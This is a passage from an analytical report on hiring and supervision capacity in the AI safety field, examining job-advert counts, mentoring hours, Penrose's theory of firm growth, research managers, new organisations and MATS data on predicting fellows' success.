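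Employers clearly do hire people from fellowships, but these figures don't separate a 22-year-old graduate from a 35-year-old engineer. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* includes testimonials from an undergraduate who worked with Redwood Research on ways to control untrusted AI systems, and from a fellow with no academic background who became a contractor for METR and helped evaluate GPT-4 before its release. The second fellow might not have met METR's 2026 requirements for a research post, but this was contract work several years earlier. The testimonials show that exceptions happen but can't show how often, because MATS presumably chose ones that would attract applicants.

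METR's selection process leaves some room for similar exceptions. Its *Careers* page lists stages such as coding screens, take-home tests and an in-person trial of about two days. Someone with a short CV could do well in these if METR lets them reach that point.

Looking up individual hires would give better evidence. Christopher Clay manually examined more than 600 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships to see where they had gone. A researcher could do the same for everyone an organisation hired in the past year, recording their years of relevant work before the start date, any fellowships, and the requirements in the original advert. This would show whether, for example, METR had advertised for an experienced researcher and hired someone 18 months out of university. The employer's own records would be more reliable than online profiles, which often leave out unpaid research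 and part-time work.

### Posts that employers never advertise

All the advert counts miss private hiring. 80,000 Hours often hears from employers who would love to hire people with decades of experience but may not advertise for them publicly. Zurek also expects senior and leadership roles to be heavily underrepresented. The AIS Hiring Snapshot concludes that its figures, if anything, understate how hard it is to enter the field early in a career.

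That would be true if most of the hidden posts were senior, but employers also hire juniors privately. The hiring managers and research leads whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 put more trust in having worked with someone, or in a strong recommendation from a colleague they respected, than in credentials, interviews or even publications. A mentor who has supervised a fellow for three months already has that experience and can offer the fellow a job without advertising it. However, internal hiring for implementation posts at frontier labs hides demand for experienced people.

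The size of the bias depends on how the two advertising rates compare. Suppose employers hire 40 juniors and 60 experienced people in a year, so the true junior share is 40%. The figures below are invented.

| Hiring practice | Junior posts advertised | Experienced posts advertised | Junior share of adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers advertise half of each | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Employers fill most junior posts from fellowships | 10 | 30 | 25% |
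| Employers fill most experienced posts through contacts | 30 | 15 | 67% |

The ratio of junior to experienced adverts equals the true ratio of junior to experienced posts times the fraction of junior posts advertised, divided by the fraction of experienced posts advertised. If employers advertise only half of each, a count of adverts is half the true total but still gives the correct junior share.

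A one-day count also depends on how long each post stays open. In the first row, if experienced posts stayed open three times as long as junior ones, the junior share on an average day would fall from 40% to about 18%. A low figure like the Snapshot's could therefore make junior hiring look rarer than it is, even if employers advertised both kinds of post equally often.

Some adverts, by contrast, would exaggerate demand if counted as vacancies, because they aren't for a job that is currently open. Besides METR's general form, the AI Security Institute keeps a pool for researchers whose ideas don't fit its current teams, and contacts them if a suitable post comes up.

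Employers can also need people without having a vacancy, advertised or private. In the same interviews, MATS found that some larger organisations had room for more staff but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits. Only surveys and interviews can find this sort of demand. But MATS picked its 23 interviewees using its own knowledge of the field, so employers it doesn't know could have quite different needs. This demand is also of little help to applicants until the organisation has permission to hire.

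## Working out how many juniors a team can take on

An organisation with money, permission to hire and hundreds of applicants can still turn away promising juniors because nobody has time to supervise them. AI safety employers often give this reason. A team can check whether it applies by estimating its supervision capacity, which is the number of juniors its senior staff can guide at once without the work getting worse.

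### What employers told MATS

The main evidence comes from the 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025. John Teichman conducted them all and wrote the report, with guidance from Kidd. Most interviewees were team leads, programme leads, founders or hiring managers. They came from labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies, and more of them worked on technical research than on governance.

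The interviewees traced the problem to a shortage of senior researchers. Each one can mentor only so many juniors before quality suffers, even if there is money to hire more. An organisation that grows too fast may overload its senior researchers. Employers therefore look for people who need very little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute immediately. They also rely heavily on references from people they trust, because a bad hire would use up time they can't spare.

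Teichman presents the report as a synthesis of impressions and gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether four or twenty interviewees described this problem. The report also gives no figure for how many juniors one senior can mentor. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked. MATS has a stake in the answer, since it trains juniors outside the organisations that might hire them, and the report ends by inviting donations. Employers may also prefer this explanation, because it is easier to tell applicants that nobody has time to train them than to tell them that someone else was better.

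Two exceptions are the larger organisations with capped headcounts and the implementation posts that frontier labs fill internally. Giving every senior engineer a free afternoon each week would not open the implementation posts to recent graduates, because the work takes software skills that people usually build over years in industry.

### Supervision hours in one team

A team's capacity depends on three quantities:

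juniors = seniors × weekly hours each senior gives ÷ weekly hours each junior needs

In this invented example, four seniors each give juniors 8 hours a week, or 32 hours in total. If each junior needs 6 hours, the team can take five, but only if the seniors share. Each senior can supervise one junior alone and has two hours left, so the fifth junior needs time from at least three of them. If the seniors work on unrelated projects and can't share, the team can take only four.

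| Change to the example | Hours available | Hours per junior | Juniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 6 | 5 |
| Each senior gives 4 hours | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| Each senior gives 12 hours | 48 | 6 | 8 |
| One senior leaves | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| Juniors need 4 hours | 32 | 4 | 8 |
| Juniors need 10 hours | 32 | 10 | 3 |

The hours a junior needs are the hardest part to estimate, because seniors also read drafts, review code and answer unplanned questions outside meetings. MATS's minimum of one hour a week with a mentor is too low for an employer to plan with, because it leaves out the mentor's work between meetings and most fellows also have a research manager. At that rate, the same team could take 32 juniors. A team that already has a junior could get a better figure by asking its seniors to log, for a few weeks, all the time they spend on that person.

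Training people before they start may reduce the hours of supervision they need. *Organization Design for Complex Worlds* (2026) presents an economic model of how firms divide up work. In the model, training and managers' attention can substitute for each other. Trained workers act more predictably, so a firm gains less from managing them closely. But training can raise or lower the best team size, depending on the conditions, so an employer shouldn't assume that a recruit who has been through ARENA leaves room for another junior.

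Some supervision is also hard to cut. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) models a manager's capacity as available time divided by the time each worker takes up, and splits the time per worker into a part that better tools can shrink and a part that they can't. The tools in the model are AI agents, but the same reasoning applies to any help. Suppose that two of a junior's six hours are spent on judgements only a senior can make, such as whether to believe a result. Halving the other four hours would let the team take eight juniors, and eliminating them would let it take 16, the most that any amount of help could allow.

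Capacity is the number of juniors a team can supervise at one time, so the number it can hire each year depends on how quickly they become independent. A team with five places could hire ten people a year if each needed six months of supervision, but only five every two years if each needed two years.

The same arithmetic helps explain why employers are so selective. Suppose an experienced hire needs two hours of supervision a week, and a junior needs six and gets half as much done. The junior uses six times as much supervision for the same amount of work. If the junior also earns half as much, an employer short of money gets equal value from either, but one short of supervision time has a strong reason to choose the experienced person. This comparison covers only the first months and doesn't account for how much the junior might improve.

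Eight hours a week isn't a natural limit, though. Six hours is 15% of a 40-hour week, so a junior who adds more than 15% of a senior's output makes up for the senior's time, leaving salary aside. That seems a fairly low bar. Seniors might still refuse to supervise for 20 hours a week, for good reasons. Their research may need long uninterrupted stretches, weak work takes time to check, and many chose research because they didn't want to manage people. But an employer with no supervision capacity has to some extent chosen to spend its seniors' time on other things.

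### How fast the number of supervisors can grow

Juniors can eventually become supervisors. If each senior trains two juniors over three years, and half of those juniors go on to supervise, the number of supervisors doubles in that time, growing by about 26% a year. This is roughly feasible for the team of four, whose five places provide 15 years of supervised work over three years, or just under two years for each of eight juniors.

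| Change to the assumptions | Supervisors after three years, for each one now | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 26% |
| Each senior trains one junior | 1.5 | 14% |
| Each senior trains four juniors | 3.0 | 44% |
| A quarter of juniors become supervisors | 1.5 | 14% |
| All juniors become supervisors | 3.0 | 44% |
| A fifth of current supervisors leave | 1.8 | 22% |
| Training takes two years | 2.8 | 41% |
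| Training takes five years | 1.5 | 15% |

The starting figure of 26% is close to Kidd's estimate of 25% for the field's growth. Since the inputs are invented, the match is a coincidence and doesn't support either number.

The model is more useful for testing growth targets. In the November 2025 essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd considers what it would take to make the field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At 26% a year, the number of supervisors would grow only about sixfold in that time. Tenfold growth needs 33% a year, which would require about 70% of juniors to become supervisors instead of half. Hundredfold growth needs 78% a year, which these assumptions rule out even if every junior became a supervisor. To grow that fast, the field would have to train people much faster, give each supervisor many more juniors, or bring in experienced people from elsewhere.

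### Penrose on the growth of firms

The idea that supervision limits growth is much older than AI safety. The economist Edith Penrose set it out in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). According to *Edith Penrose* (Langlois, 2024), the theory came out of a summer Penrose spent inside the Hercules Powder Company, a chemicals manufacturer, in 1954.

Penrose argued that a firm's current managers limit how many new ones it can absorb. Mahoney (2009) summarises the argument in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*, writing that a firm needs its existing managers "even to greet, let alone to install and instruct, the new personnel". Managers become a team by working together, and a firm can't get that experience by hiring. If it grows faster than people can gain the experience, it becomes less efficient. Once the newcomers have learned the work, the existing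 managers have time for another round of growth. The limit therefore applies to a firm's rate of growth and not to its size.

Kor and Mahoney (2004) include technical talent as well as managers in this bottleneck, which makes the argument easier to apply to a research organisation. Employers who hire only experienced people reduce the burden on their senior staff but don't remove it, because someone with ten years in machine learning still has to learn from the same busy seniors how this particular team works.

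*Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* describes a prediction that firms that have grown quickly will slow down in the next period. *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 144,705 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2019, although its abstract gives a smaller sample of 128,368. It repeated a study of 11,525 Swedish firms from 1987 to 1996. In both countries, firms that had added more staff through ordinary hiring later grew more slowly through such hiring.

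The two studies had different results for buying other firms, which brings in experienced managers all at once. Firms in Sweden hired faster after an acquisition. Firms in the Netherlands hired more slowly at first, especially small and young ones, and faster only after two to four years. If acquisitions are any guide, an AI safety organisation that took on a whole team of experienced outsiders might wait years for the extra capacity.

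These results are consistent with Penrose's explanation but don't rule out others. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues acknowledge that a growing firm may also slow down because it has used up its easiest opportunities. They also dropped surviving firms that had fewer than 20 employees in the final year, which would exclude many AI safety nonprofits. FAR.AI and Anthropic's alignment science team, among others, have recently grown very quickly. Penrose's theory allows for such bursts but predicts a slowdown afterwards, so headcounts over the next few years would be a useful test.

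### Other reasons to turn juniors away

A rejected applicant usually can't tell whether the employer lacked supervisors, money or interest. One way to find out is to ask what the employer would do with an extra supervisor or a larger salary budget.

| Possible cause | With an extra supervisor | With more money for salaries | What else one would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little supervision | Hires more juniors | Hires few more juniors | Funded posts stay open |
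| Too little money | Changes little | Hires more people | Few posts are open |
| Capped headcount | Changes little | Changes little | Seniors have time to spare |
| Trained staff leave for better pay | Changes little | Hires more juniors if it can match outside offers | Employers avoid paying for training |
| Plenty of ready applicants | Still hires the readiest | Hires more people, but still the readiest | Posts fill quickly |

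Like the MATS interviews, a statement by Anthropic's interpretability team suggests that teams have too little supervision to offer. In April 2024, as a commenter on *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* pointed out, the team expected its growth to be "bottlenecked on management capacity". Anthropic had far more money than most employers in the field, so a tight budget was unlikely to be the real reason. However, the statement concerned only one team and is more than two years old.

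MATS's own figures, however, suggest that plenty of people are willing to supervise, at least for a few months. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reports that applications from would-be mentors were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, compared with 1.8 for would-be fellows. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Most of those it rejected might have been poor mentors, or MATS may have had no room for them. Mentoring a fellow whom someone else pays is also a smaller commitment than managing an employee. But if even a third of the rejected mentors would have done a decent job, the field has unused capacity for supervision.

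A shortage of money was a more plausible explanation in 2023, when people in the field described funding as tight and named organisations that had cut back hiring for lack of it. By January 2026, Kidd was describing employers with money and unfilled posts. Employers short of money should also be keen on juniors, who usually cost less, but the adverts show little sign of that. Money and supervision can be hard to separate, though, because a nonprofit can run short of money when its funder is short of experienced staff. In 2023 a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, reported being the only person there who worked mainly on technical research grants, and said that short staffing limited what the team could evaluate.

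The MATS interviews support the idea that a headcount cap limits how many juniors some larger organisations can take on, but they don't show how many organisations this affects. Hiring an extra supervisor at one of them would leave slightly less room for juniors, because the supervisor would take a place that a junior might have had.

A team that trains juniors can lose them to employers that pay better. Running experiments on language models is useful to almost any employer in the field. Economists call teaching such skills general training, as opposed to training that is useful to only one firm. One employer pays for it, and another can then hire the trained person. Suppose a nonprofit spends six hours of senior staff time a week training a recruit for 50 weeks, and that time is worth $150 an hour. The training costs $45,000. If the researcher is then worth $30,000 a year more to the nonprofit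 than their salary, they must stay another 18 months for the nonprofit to break even. If a frontier lab hires them six months after the training ends, the nonprofit is $30,000 short.

Trainees can cover the cost by accepting low pay while they learn, or a donor can cover it. AI safety fellowships combine the two, so their popularity fits this explanation. A donor also has less reason to mind if the trainee moves to a lab's safety team, because the donor wants the research done and may not care who employs the researcher. But this can't be the main reason for the shortage of junior posts. Frontier labs pay the most and are the least likely to lose staff to rival offers, yet they also want experienced people. The MATS interview report doesn't mention the problem. And in a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd estimated that 22% of MATS alumni were doing safety work at for-profit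 companies of any kind, so most had not moved to a lab for higher pay.

Losing seniors may matter more than losing juniors. When one senior leaves the example team for a lab, the team loses a quarter of its supervision hours and one of its five junior places.

An employer with 600 applications may prefer the person who can start work with the least help, even if it has enough staff to supervise juniors. Some disappointed applicants contrast this with technology companies during the pandemic, which hired aggressively and trained people who weren't a perfect fit because they urgently needed staff. These applicants argue that employers who don't do the same can't need people as badly as they claim.

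Many posts stay open for months, though they would fill quickly if this were the whole explanation. But slow hiring has other causes. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* blames recruiters who lack expertise and an agreed standard for what makes a good candidate, and so fear making a mistake and favour people they already know. Better selection might help with that, but more supervisors wouldn't.

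The most likely explanation is that senior staff have too little time to supervise juniors, and a surplus of applicants makes it easy for employers to avoid finding more. If applications became scarce, the same employers would probably find a few more hours a week for training. A funder could test this fairly cheaply by offering one group of employers a junior's salary and a similar group a part-time supervisor, then comparing how many juniors each group took on.

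### Hiring research managers

If seniors are short of time, someone else could take over part of the supervision. MATS has done this on a large scale with research managers, who each support around six fellows. They help fellows plan their work, stay productive and communicate with their mentors. Jeffrey Heninger, one of the managers, says that some fellows want detailed discussion of their research, some want help with scheduling, and others mainly need to talk about the strain of an intensive programme.

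Fellows estimate that research management helps them get 18% more done on average. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, points out that across six fellows this adds up to slightly more than one extra fellow's work. Filan considers it "plausible but not obvious" that the numbers can be taken at face value. The fellows had to guess how much they would have done without help, and people tend to be generous about someone who has supported them for months. One former fellow put the gain at more than 100%. MATS also published these figures in a post recruiting research managers.

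An employer also needs to know how many hours a research manager saves the seniors. In the example team, if a manager handled two of the six hours of senior time each junior needs, capacity would rise from five juniors to eight. This would take 16 hours of the manager's week. A manager who saved the seniors no time but made each junior 18% more productive would add the equivalent of 0.9 of a junior. The MATS estimate measures fellows' output, not mentors' time, so it can't be used to tell which case is closer to the truth. Managers do much that a busy mentor might have skipped, such as listening to an anxious fellow. That work improves the research without freeing the mentor to take on anyone else.

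Research managers would be little help if they were all senior researchers who had given up supervising. MATS looks for technical knowledge and research experience, and many of its managers have advanced degrees. But Filan decided against a research career after starting an AI doctorate, and Heninger came from plasma physics and had taught undergraduates for several years. Neither was likely to be running a safety team otherwise. The role seems to draw on people who enjoy research and teaching but don't want to lead a research agenda, so it is one of the more promising ways to help small technical teams. It wouldn't help an organisation with capped headcount, because the manager would take up a place.

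### Starting new organisations

A new organisation doesn't automatically add supervision, so starting more of them may not create places for the applicants that existing ones can't absorb. Suppose two of the four seniors in the example leave to found an organisation, and running it halves the time they can give to juniors. The old team now has 16 hours for supervision and can take two juniors. The new one has eight hours and can take one. Together they have three junior places, down from five.

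Founding a new organization adds places for juniors only if it uses supervision capacity that would otherwise go unused. The founders might be people from a lab where a headcount cap left them nobody to supervise, experienced managers from another industry, or fairly junior researchers who turn out to be good supervisors.

Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded Apollo Research, made an argument of this kind in 2023, after Apollo's first hiring round attracted far more good candidates than it could take. He guessed that the field had twice as many suitable people as places if he counted only those who could contribute within about a month, and 20 times as many if he included those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. At the higher figure, most of the surplus candidates need supervision, so new organisations could absorb them only by providing it.

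Hobbhahn replied that good mentors are less rare than people assume. Every senior researcher started as a junior, and many fairly junior people in AI safety have managed others elsewhere or have good research instincts. Many of the best mentors work at large labs, where they have little reason to take on newcomers. Hobbhahn also thought a group could start without an original agenda and spend a year replicating and extending other people's work. The downside of failure seemed small, because most of the people involved would not otherwise have been working on safety and could move on if the group closed. Hobbhahn suggested that funders pay groups of up to five people for about a year, at $100,000 to $300,000 per person.

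Failure does little harm to rejected applicants, but this is less true of founders who already supervise people. The Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that new organisations with young, inexperienced founders often brought complications for funders too, and that the bar for funding someone to start an organisation was higher than for funding the same person's training.

Kidd makes a similar case in *AI safety undervalues founders*, arguing that the field gives more status to researchers than to people who build organisations, and that funders have sometimes deliberately held back young organisations. Kidd wants incubators, more funding for new organisations, and more publicity for founders. Kidd admits to having less evidence than would be ideal and a conflict of interest as a founder, and credits ChatGPT as co-author.

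In the comments, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, objected that founding an AI safety organisation is very hard without experience in the field. Founders constantly have to judge which work is worth doing. A junior employee can defer to a mentor on this, but a founder usually can't, and may not find out for a long time that a decision was wrong. Nanda thought this applied even to organisations working on an established research agenda, and struggled to recall a successful one without a highly experienced co-founder. Encouraging juniors in particular to found organisations therefore seemed a poor idea to Nanda.

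Another commenter asked whether Apollo was a counterexample. Kidd replied that its chief operating officer, Chris Akin, was highly experienced and had joined shortly after it began. Someone else pointed out that Nanda had meant experience in AI safety, which Akin didn't appear to have. Nobody settled the point. If Apollo did start without that experience, it is a good counterexample, but one success is little evidence of how many similar groups would fail.

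Kidd also argued from Nanda's own career. Nanda had relatively few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first approached them about mentoring, but later became one of the field's most productive mentors. Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organisations, and suggested pairing technical people with good operators. Kidd thought training programmes and advocacy groups could manage with less research skill. Nanda's example supports giving promising people an early chance to supervise, but mentoring a few fellows inside an established programme is much safer than founding an organisation.

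Founders also lose time to administration. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations* warns about weak governance, neglected basic administration, poor coordination and hiring people in the wrong order. Its writer has 12 years' experience of setting up operations at young nonprofits in other sectors, but is new to AI safety and asks for corrections. If a founder-researcher loses ten hours a week to contracts and payroll, an early operations hire could free enough time for them to supervise another junior.

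The other main objection was that faster growth would lower the quality of the field. Kidd replied in the essay that funders and advanced programmes can keep their standards high however many people apply. Most talented people work outside AI safety, so growth need not lower the average, and Kidd expects it to do more good overall even if the average falls. A commenter who hires for Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, answered that some rejected applicants stay around and learn to imitate whatever the selectors look for, which makes good candidates harder to identify. The same commenter said that anyone who just wanted the field to grow could join a large organisation such as Anthropic, which could absorb "tons of talent". If so, supervision is scarcer at small nonprofits than at the big labs.

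They also disagreed about MATS. The commenter thought the typical fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts and that half couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd rejected that estimate and said that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved, while the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The acceptance rate doesn't help Kidd's case much, because it would also fall if more weak candidates applied. A fellow who attended the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had slipped slightly, and that the eighth had fewer people who stood out but also fewer very weak participants.

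Kidd conceded that mentors increasingly selected for skill at running experiments and cared less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. Both sides could therefore be right about the fellows. Someone who is excellent at experiments may need few hours of supervision on a project that a senior has chosen. But supervisors and founders have to choose the projects. A programme that selects mainly for experimental skill could make its fellows easier to employ without producing many people who can choose projects.

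## Judging a candidate with little track record

An employer with enough time to supervise one junior still has to choose which one. Someone who has worked in machine learning for six years has gained skills and also has evidence of them, because two or three employers have seen the work and kept paying for it, and former colleagues can describe it. A recent graduate may be just as able, but a thesis and a three-month project are much weaker evidence.

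Doubt about a candidate matters more when senior time is scarce. At the six hours a week from the earlier example, a bad hire who stays for six months takes up 156 hours of supervision. Suppose two applicants look equally good on average, but the experienced one is almost certainly decent, while the junior could turn out excellent or hopeless. An employer who can't easily end the appointment should choose the experienced one. If the appointment can end after a month, a hopeless junior takes up only 24 senior hours, and the chance of an excellent one may be worth that. So a lot depends on how well an employer can tell excellent juniors from hopeless ones, and how much senior time that takes.

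### What predicted success at MATS

MATS can compare what applicants submitted with how their mentors later rated them. Mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, and MATS averages the four into a rating out of ten.

MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* first measures how well scores on a timed coding test predicted admission, using AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

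| Cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and mentors' ratings (correlation) | Variation in ratings explained by all application features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% |

In cohort 9.0, the admitted applicant had the higher coding score in 78 pairs out of 100. This is partly circular, since MATS used the scores to help select people. But among admitted fellows, coding scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. Each cohort had only 57 to 71 fellows with both figures, but combining all three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.05, so a strong positive relationship among fellows is unlikely.

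The last column comes from MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which covers three cohorts of 57, 67 and 55 fellows. It combines the coding score with education and a background assessment. For the two later cohorts, it adds reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. The text beneath the table gives the share explained as under 25%, and MATS repeats "at most ~25%" in its overall summary, even though the figures right below it are 34% and 26%. The sample sizes are also inconsistent, because MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists 37 and 58 fellows for the first two cohorts.

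The lower claim may still be closer to the truth because a model with many features and few people partly fits noise, though MATS doesn't give this reason. On one reading of the description, the model had five features in the first cohort and nine in the others. The standard correction would then cut the three figures to about 0%, 23% and 12%.

The first cohort had no reviewers' scores, so the higher figures for later cohorts suggest that a careful reader of the application picks up something that degrees and coding tests miss. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. MATS considers the score for publication record the most consistent predictor, and in its *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* that score was also the strongest predictor of later papers for the two cohorts that had it. It helps little with applicants who have not had time to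 publish.

MATS concludes that selectors can hope to spot the people least likely to succeed, but that ranking applicants within the top fifth is largely guesswork. The claim about the top fifth seems right. The evidence that selectors can spot the people least likely to succeed is weaker than it looks, because it mostly shows that mentors rarely chose applicants with low scores, so nobody knows how those applicants would have done.

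### References and work tests

Among types of reference, those from AI safety organisations most strongly predicted selection. According to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked (put on a list of people they would take) 19.6% of summer 2026 applicants with such a referee and 7.2% of those without one. For referees from academic machine learning, the figures were 11.3% and 7.1%. Applicants with a referee from an unrelated industry were ranked less often than those without one (4.4% against 9.2%), a discouraging result for career changers.

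Much of this advantage probably comes from having already worked in the field. Among applicants to empirical projects who got as far as mentors, the presence of a safety referee had an AUC of only 0.57. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* also checks later performance for one cohort, in which the 32 fellows with a safety referee had an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. The gap could easily be chance, and having a safety referee added nothing to predictions that already used the reviewers' scores. But both analyses looked only at where referees worked, not what they wrote, so a detailed account from someone who had supervised the applicant could be far more useful than these figures suggest.

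MATS also tested applicants for research taste, the ability to choose promising questions, scope them well and drop bad ones without being told. Applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of those in the top tier and 12% of those in the bottom one. The results were almost unrelated to MATS's overall application score, so the test measured something the application didn't. But it was easy to cheat on. MATS flagged 24 of the 393 people who took it for misusing AI tools, and their average score was as high as the top tier's. Mentors ranked only three of them, but an employer who looked at scores alone might have hired several.

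Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a project that gives applicants a five-hour take-home research-engineering task. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that, among the 87 people who finished the task, results had a correlation of only 0.05 with the overall application score and 0.15 with the coding test. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

Mentors' ratings are an imperfect measure too. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that one factor explains 60% to 69% of the variation across the four ratings. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which mentors form a general impression and score everything to match, although some fellows may be good at everything. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* puts the correlation between mentors' ratings and reviewers' grades of fellows' research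 plans at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in successive cohorts. No application form could predict both assessments well if they agree so little.

### Studying only the people admitted

All the comparisons with mentors' ratings leave out the applicants MATS rejected. This can make a useful test look useless, a problem known as range restriction. Suppose test scores and performance are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 across all applicants, and a programme admits people on the test alone. A researcher who studied only the people admitted would find the correlations below.

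| Share of applicants admitted | Correlation among those admitted |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.33 |
| Top quarter | 0.27 |
| Top tenth | 0.23 |
| Top twentieth | 0.21 |

In MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, the overall application score has an AUC of 0.82 for predicting which applicants mentors ranked, but only 0.68 among those who reached the mentors.

Range restriction alone wouldn't reduce a correlation of 0.5 to zero. But MATS weighs several qualities, so a weak coder usually gets in only by being strong in some other way, and low coding scores among fellows therefore tend to go with other strengths. The separate ratings fit this explanation, since coding scores had correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 with mentors' ratings for commitment to the mission, but correlations close to zero with their ratings for domain skill.

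MATS recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. That is reasonable when choosing between people who are already strong, but the data can't show that the test is useless for initial screening. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* gives a little evidence that it helps there. MATS advanced 14 people whose overall scores were too low to qualify but whose coding scores were in the top 10%, and mentors ranked five of them. MATS compares them with the 14 lowest-scoring regular entrants, none of whom mentors ranked. That comparison makes the test look more useful than it is, because those entrants had an average overall score of 0.06, against 2.55 for the strong coders. Mentors ranked 19% of everyone at that stage, so five out of 14 is better than average, but the difference could be luck.

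Range restriction can also become an excuse for keeping a test that doesn't work. Hiring researchers routinely adjust their estimates upwards to allow for it, but *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that many of these adjustments were much too large. Selection methods remain useful, but their average correlations with job performance are about 0.10 to 0.20 lower than researchers had thought. Structured interviews ranked highest of the methods compared. In these, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers against fixed criteria.

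### Seeing someone at work

Employers who spoke to MATS trust direct experience of working with someone more than any credential. Observing people can lead to different conclusions from reading their applications, as in Neel Nanda's part of MATS, where Nanda trains a group for five weeks before choosing fellows. In summer 2026, 23 of these trainees also went through the normal application process. Mentors ranked five of the nine who passed its scoring stage and eight of the 14 who failed, almost the same proportion. However, Nanda had already picked all 23 from a larger field and probably did most of the ranking, so this doesn't prove that Nanda's judgement was better than the application scoring.

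Employers suggested three ways to get more of this evidence. The easiest is for every fellow to leave with a structured evaluation of their research taste, speed, communication and independence, which might take their mentor an hour or two to write. One complaint MATS heard about ordinary academic references was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Mentors already give fellows an average of 7.2 to 7.5 out of ten, and because of the halo effect, they would probably score taste and independence on their overall impression of the fellow. An employer would need to know how the same mentor rated other fellows. Specific examples, such as a time when the fellow abandoned a failing experiment without being told to, would help more than scores.

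Another suggestion is a four-week work trial used only to decide whom to hire. MATS reports that this could assess four to five times as many people as a three-month project, but would produce less research. The shorter length alone would allow only three times as many, so the estimate must assume larger groups or less supervision for each person. Like full-time fellowships, these trials suit students better than working engineers.

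Nanda's training phase is close to a working example. Applicants in 2025 did a research task lasting 12 to 20 hours, according to the listing *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*. About 32 then joined a paid five-week online phase, and the best eight or so went on to 12 weeks of research in Berkeley. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) advertised the same five-week format for the following round, again for about 32 people. An older page, MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, lists the five-week stipend as both $4,200 and $4,800. At those rates, stipends for 32 trainees would cost $134,000 to $154,000, or about $17,000 to $19,000 for each person who went on. The phase also helps some people who don't go on. Nanda has said that five trainees in one cohort found other MATS mentors through it.

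Other employers wanted to observe people for longer, because they found that three months often isn't enough to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. At six hours a week, observing one person for six months takes as much senior time as observing six or seven people for four weeks each. A month is probably enough to rule people out, but independence shows only when a project goes wrong and the mentor leaves the fellow to deal with it. Nanda's format combines the two by using a short trial to decide who gets a longer one.

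### When waiting costs more than a bad hire

Seven of the career changers interviewed in 2026 complained about cautious hiring, and some contrasted it with the risks the field takes in making grants. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another, who had worked at large technology companies, said the best hiring processes there ended with an offer to the first candidate who met every requirement.

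Whether to keep looking depends on the cost of leaving the post empty and the cost of a bad hire. Suppose a good hire would add $10,000 of value a month after salary, so three more months of searching costs $30,000. If a bad hire would cost $60,000, including senior staff's time, waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a bad hire by at least 50 percentage points. If a bad hire would cost $200,000, a 15-point cut is enough. Three more months of advertising could conceivably cut the chance by 15 points, but is very unlikely to cut it by 50. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a longer search might also find someone better.

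Employers can partly control how much harm a bad hire does. They can set a clear probation period that ends with a real decision about whether to keep the person, and they can give a new junior a project that nobody else depends on. Neither precaution helps much with a head of security or a chief executive, so a long search makes more sense for those roles.

An employer can have a low acceptance rate without being too cautious. Kidd puts MATS's hiring rate for operations posts at about 2% and attributes this to the number of applicants. An employer with one vacancy and 50 applicants can hire only 2% of them, however relaxed its standards are. Kidd also thinks that many such posts, in finance or facilities for example, don't need deep commitment to AI safety, while specialist and leadership posts justify more selectivity. The time a post stays open after qualified people have applied is better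 evidence of excessive caution, but nobody seems to have collected that data.

### Who benefits from trying out a newcomer

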